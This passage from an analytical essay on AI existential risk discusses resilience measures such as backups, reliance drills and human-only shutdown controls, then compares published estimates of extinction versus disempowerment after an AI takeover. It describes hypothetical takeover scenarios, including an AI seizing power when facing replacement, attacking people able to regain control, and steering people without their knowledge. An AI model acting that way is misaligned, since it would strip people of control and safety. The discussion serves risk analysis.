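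Such preparations would make a shutdown easier to justify. In the earlier example, if food reserves and local power supplies cut the death toll from 80 million to 8 million, each threshold for acting would fall by a factor of ten. Officials might then act in time, though they would also be more likely to shut everything down over a false alarm.

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backups, alternative communications and tested procedures for running essential services in a reduced form. They warn that a backup may depend on the infrastructure it is meant to replace. A hospital's paper records are little help if the locations of its medicines are recorded only in an AI system, and a manual control room is useless if nobody has worked in it for ten years.

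Regular practice could prevent this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", which organisations can use to check whether staff depend too heavily on AI. *The enrichment paradox* presents a model in which, when AI is highly capable, doing a fifth of all tasks without it preserves 92 percent more skill than in the baseline case. That figure depends on the model being accurate, and people use AI because it is convenient, so a compulsory day without it each week would be unpopular and would lose some of its benefits. Keeping only a reserve of experts in practice might achieve much of the same result. In the surgeon example, keeping 1,000 in practice instead of 100 would shorten the recovery by about two decades.

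Gruetzemacher also wants to ensure that people can still regain control. Robots could have a hardware check that stops them working unless people periodically renew their authorisation. Large power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. He says many people ignore this kind of planning because they share Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a superintelligence would be unmanageable. He replies that people don't need to outsmart it if their defences rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around.

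That answer depends on Gruetzemacher's assumption that systems which are secure today would hold against a superintelligence, which his opponents deny. Most modern cryptography relies on unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, and a much more capable AI might find an easy way to solve them. A switch works only if the people guarding it are reliable. An AI that already ruled could also build new robots and power stations without any of these controls. Resilience therefore offers very little protection against a superintelligence that has consolidated its power.

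It matters much more before then, when Nesov expects most of the danger, and after takeovers that fail. Good fallbacks are also useful if people lose control gradually, or if a shutdown turns out to be a mistake.

Gruetzemacher hopes that strong defences would also deter an AI, because it would be less sure that a takeover would succeed. But they could make an attempt more likely if the AI expected its developers to replace it soon. He accepts that such a system might take large risks, since it would have little to lose. The danger could be greater still for survivors after a takeover. By Soares's reasoning about rivals, people who could still run their own power stations and factories would look more threatening than people who couldn't. An AI that was strong but not yet secure might therefore attack people who still had the means to regain control and leave helpless people alone.

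## How likely these outcomes are thought to be

People who estimate the probability of an AI disaster often give one number for everything from extinction to a comfortable life under AI rule. A few estimate these outcomes separately, and they disagree at least as much about whether people would survive a takeover as about whether one will happen.

### Estimates that separate death from disempowerment

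Christiano gave the most detailed set of estimates in 2023, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lists them all. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, made up of 15 percent for AI that people build and 7 percent for smarter AI that those systems build later. He gave a 20 percent chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 points of that, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, account for 9. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years, which is the sum of 22 percent for takeover, 9 percent for other mass deaths, and 15 percent for mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia.

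The chance of a bad future in which most people live is therefore

46 − 20 = 26 percent

AI takeover accounts for 11 of these 26 percentage points. The other 15 involve no takeover and could include dictatorships run by people, so they are only partly relevant to misaligned AI.

The subtraction is rough because the time windows differ. Christiano counted deaths only within ten years but set no deadline for takeover, though he said almost all of the takeover risk fell within that period. If, in another 3 percent of futures, AI took over and killed most people after the ten years, as one reader supposed, the 11 points would fall to 8. Because "most" means more than half, a future in which 40 percent of people died would still count as one in which most people live.

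Greenblatt's original estimates, a 25 percent chance of extinction and an average of about half of all people dead, assume that AI has taken over. He later put the chance of a misaligned takeover at around 40 percent. This implies about a 10 percent chance of a takeover that kills everyone and a 30 percent chance of one that some people survive. In 2026 his colleague Buck Shlegeris put the chance of a takeover within ten years at 35 percent and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow, which implies about a 9 percent chance of a takeover with no survivors and a 26 percent chance of one with some.

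John Clark Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), disagrees with Greenblatt and expects AI to kill either relatively few people or everyone. He gives these odds:

- 29 percent for extinction, or for a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions
- 8 percent for a superintelligence that kills between 1 and 99 percent of people
- 63 percent for one that kills fewer than 1 percent

These are overall odds, and the 63 percent includes futures in which AI never takes over. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die. He doesn't show how he gets this figure, but it follows if takeover covers only the first two outcomes and the second kills half of humanity on average:

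(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

If he calculated it that way, he assigns almost no probability to a takeover that kills hardly anybody, which is how several of the more comfortable outcomes would begin. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 points, the expected toll would fall to about 70 percent.

Levin's reasons mostly count against a partial death toll. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Armies and hospitals keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. Similarly, most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. These are decent reasons to doubt that an AI would kill about half of humanity. But Greenblatt's 50 percent is an average, which could also come from a mix of takeovers that kill almost nobody and takeovers that kill everyone.

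Levin's remaining argument is a bigger problem for Greenblatt. Levin says that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a deranged or malicious persona and are not calculating anything. Such an AI might kill everyone even if it had almost nothing to gain.

Greenblatt's and Levin's overall forecasts are closer together than their estimates of 50 and 89 percent, which assume that a takeover happens. After multiplying by the chance of takeover, AI takeover kills 20 percent of humanity on average under Greenblatt's figures and 33 percent under Levin's. Christiano said his own 20 percent was also fairly close to the share of people he expected to die.

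Some people expect few survivors in bad futures. By one listener's account, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told a podcast that he put the probability of doom at about 12 percent and of extinction by 2050 at 9 percent or more. That leaves at most about 3 percent for every other kind of doom, including later extinction. The listener's own estimates were 60 percent for doom but only 10 percent for extinction by 2050.

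In December 2025, *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked EA Forum users about mass death and disempowerment separately. Assuming someone builds AGI, the median answer was 15 percent for mass loss of life and 15 percent for disempowerment without it. The first figure is based on 12 answers and the second on between five and seven, so they are weak evidence of what the forum as a whole thinks. About 80 percent of the 21 people who answered a question about definitions didn't count disempowerment as doom. The person who ran the polls gave 15 percent to mass death and 60 percent to disempowerment without it, so his probability of doom is either 15 or 75 percent, depending on the definition.

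| Who and when | Condition | Time window | Death | Survival without control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | None | Ten years after powerful AI (no deadline for takeover) | 20%: most people die | 26%: most people live, but the future is irreversibly damaged |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | AI has taken over | 300 years after takeover | 25%: everyone dies | 75%: some people survive |
| Greenblatt, with his later figure for takeover | None | No deadline for takeover | 10%: everyone dies | 30%: some people survive |
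| Nesov, 2025 | None | None given | 20%: extinction | More than 75%: permanent disempowerment with a good quality of life |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom*, December 2025 | Someone builds AGI | None given | 15%: mass loss of life | 15%: disempowerment without mass loss of life |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | None | Takeover within ten years | 9%: everyone dies | 26%: some people survive |
| Levin, 2026 | None | None given | 29%: extinction or a tiny remnant | No separate figure |

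Most people survive in a little over half of Christiano's bad futures, and humanity survives in about four fifths of Nesov's. More than a tiny remnant survives in at most about a fifth of Levin's, unless some of the futures in his 63 percent are bloodless takeovers. Much of the difference comes from disagreement about whether an AI in power would care about people even slightly, and whether it could win without a war.

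### Low and high estimates that combine the two

One reviewer who argues against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the risk from misaligned AI at just 2.6 percent. The reviewer multiplies the chances that people build superintelligence (90 percent), that it isn't aligned by default (30 percent), that people fail to align it deliberately (30 percent), that no earlier disaster makes them stop (roughly 40 percent), and that the AI could kill everyone (80 percent):

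0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

A commenter objects that mistakes in these numbers are probably correlated. Someone who is too optimistic about alignment by default is likely to be too optimistic about deliberate alignment also. If both 30 percent figures should be 60 percent, the result would be about 10 percent.

The reviewer describes the 2.6 percent as the chance of extinction in one place and as the chance that AI kills or disempowers everyone in another. It doesn't quite fit either description, because the last factor is whether an AI could kill everyone. The result therefore includes cases where an AI could do so but spares people, and leaves out cases where an AI could take power but not exterminate humanity.

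Recent warnings from inside AI companies are often clearer about death than about survival. In September 2026, a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the period as ten years. The same month, Semafor quoted Christiano describing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but that phrase gives no new figures to replace his 2023 percentages.

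### What the large surveys asked

The most widely quoted survey figure is a 5 percent median from AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In October 2023 they asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions:

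| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Because the question joins the two outcomes with "or", the median answer is not a forecast of either one alone. A researcher who answers 5 percent may be assigning all of it to extinction or all of it to disempowerment. Subtracting another survey's median for extinction would not reliably give the median for disempowerment. Suppose one person gives extinction 10 percent and disempowerment 0, another gives 0 and 10, and a third gives 2 and 2. The medians are 2 percent for extinction, 2 percent for disempowerment and 10 percent for the two together, so subtraction would give 8 percent for disempowerment instead of 2.

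The word "similarly" is another problem, because someone could reasonably think that a rich, healthy humanity living under AI rule has not suffered anything as severe as extinction, and so leave that future out. Nesov would probably include it. The question therefore covers an unknown share of the futures in which people survive without control.

Later writers often drop the second half of the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the 14.4 percent mean as "extinction risk" and then lists individual estimates, including 46 percent for Christiano, which is more than twice the chance he gave to most people dying. The paper warns that definitions of doom vary, but the list does not show that Christiano's figure includes outcomes in which a great many people survive.

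The wording of the question also affects the estimates. People asked about disaster from losing control of AI gave a higher median than people asked about disaster from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Naming a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also describe a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. People gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other rare events.

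Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the survey framed its question to researchers. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, responds in its *FAQ* to a different worry, that frightened researchers were more likely to take part. Only 15 percent of those invited did, but the invitation didn't mention risk, and people who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5 percent median. This is a good answer to the worry about who took part, but it doesn't show that respondents would have given similar odds if the question had been worded differently.

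### Who is asked

Other groups give much higher answers to similar questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to a slightly adapted version fell between 40 and 60 percent at a public event at Harvard. People who choose to attend an event about existential risk are likely to be more worried than most. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One of them put extinction below 10 percent but considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility, and said it might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

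Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models Grace and colleagues' question. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine tenths of the answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for human researchers. The models' agreement adds little evidence about the risk, because they were trained on overlapping texts that probably include the published surveys. About 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

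SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In answer to separate questions, 53 percent said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent said it was at least somewhat likely to advance beyond human control. These figures are shares of respondents, not estimates of how probable each outcome is. The gap between the two shares suggests that some people can imagine AI escaping control without destroying humanity.

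Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35 percent of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two surveys asked different questions, and a preference for slowing down doesn't show whether someone fears death or losing control more.

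### Forecasting tournaments

Organisers of forecasting tournaments need outcomes that a judge could verify, so they tend to ask about deaths or economic output. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progressed slowly until 2030, their median estimates were 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. The medians rose to 5 and 10 percent if AI progressed rapidly enough to match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

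The 10 percent covers more than extinction, because a pandemic that killed a billion people but left governments in charge would also count as a catastrophe here. It excludes a bloodless takeover that left everyone permanently powerless, so the chance of disempowerment could be higher than 10 percent.

The institute had earlier brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group gave a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. Besides extinction, the organisers counted only an extreme collapse, in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. A thriving economy run by AI would stay well above both thresholds, so it would not count as a catastrophe even if people had no say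 in it. Greenblatt told the organisers that their definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover, because he saw no reason for the economy to collapse.

### What past cases can add

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects several reference classes for superhuman AI, meaning sets of past cases similar enough to give a forecaster a starting point. They include the effects of new species on older ones, earlier inventions that seemed threatening, and the power of governments and companies. Depending on how he combines them, the average chance of human extinction by 2070 is between about 0.03 and 4 percent. The average share of humanity's resources that AI would control is between 16 and 26 percent. He concludes that the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie between the two ranges.

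The method depends heavily on which cases seem relevant. His weighted average for species driven extinct by a newly intelligent one is 6.7 percent, while his average for known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovas, is about 0.005 percent. Earlier inventions are awkward for another reason, because none of them has wiped out humanity. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. After *n* harmless cases, it gives the next one a probability of

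0.5 / (*n* + 1)

The estimated chance that the next threatening invention will cause extinction depends on how many past inventions one counts as threatening. It is about 6 percent with a count of seven and about 0.6 percent with a count of 81.

His comparison between outcomes is more useful than the percentages. In these cases, the newcomer takes resources more often than it destroys everyone else. Many animals have survived the rise of humans while losing much of their land, which gives some support to the view that disempowerment is more likely than extinction. But an average share of 20 percent of resources doesn't necessarily mean a 20 percent chance of disempowerment, because the average is the same whether AI is certain to get a fifth of everything or has a one in five chance of taking it all. Animals also survived partly because humans couldn't use every habitat, a limit that a superintelligence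 might not have.

### Why nobody can check the odds yet

Some of the remaining differences between forecasts come from what forecasters assume. Christiano's 15 percent estimate for a takeover by AI that people build allowed for their efforts to prevent it. He thought the figure would be more like 50 percent without such efforts, and that an eventual takeover might be 80 to 90 percent likely if nobody ever made any. Someone can therefore warn of a 50 percent risk if no effort is made and still forecast 15 percent.

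How a long, comfortable decline is counted also depends on the time window. If AI took over peacefully and people died out a century later as a result, the outcome would count as survival under Christiano's ten-year window but as extinction under Greenblatt's 300-year window.

Even with identical definitions, these numbers would be statements of belief, because there are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence to count, as an insurer counts house fires. Christiano said his figures had about half a significant digit, and that he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give any probability of extinction. That avoids false precision, but governments deciding how much to spend on prevention still need some idea of the odds.

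Waiting would not settle the argument quickly. Suppose someone in 2026 finds the worried group's 20 percent and the sceptics' 0.12 percent equally believable, and no catastrophe happens by 2100. The sceptics had expected that result with 99.88 percent probability and the worried group with 80 percent, so the odds shift towards the sceptics by a factor of only

0.9988 / 0.80 ≈ 1.25

After 75 years, there would be about a 56 percent chance that the sceptics' forecast had been the better one. Forecasts of disempowerment may be even harder to score, because people whom an AI had steered without their knowledge would report that they had not been disempowered.
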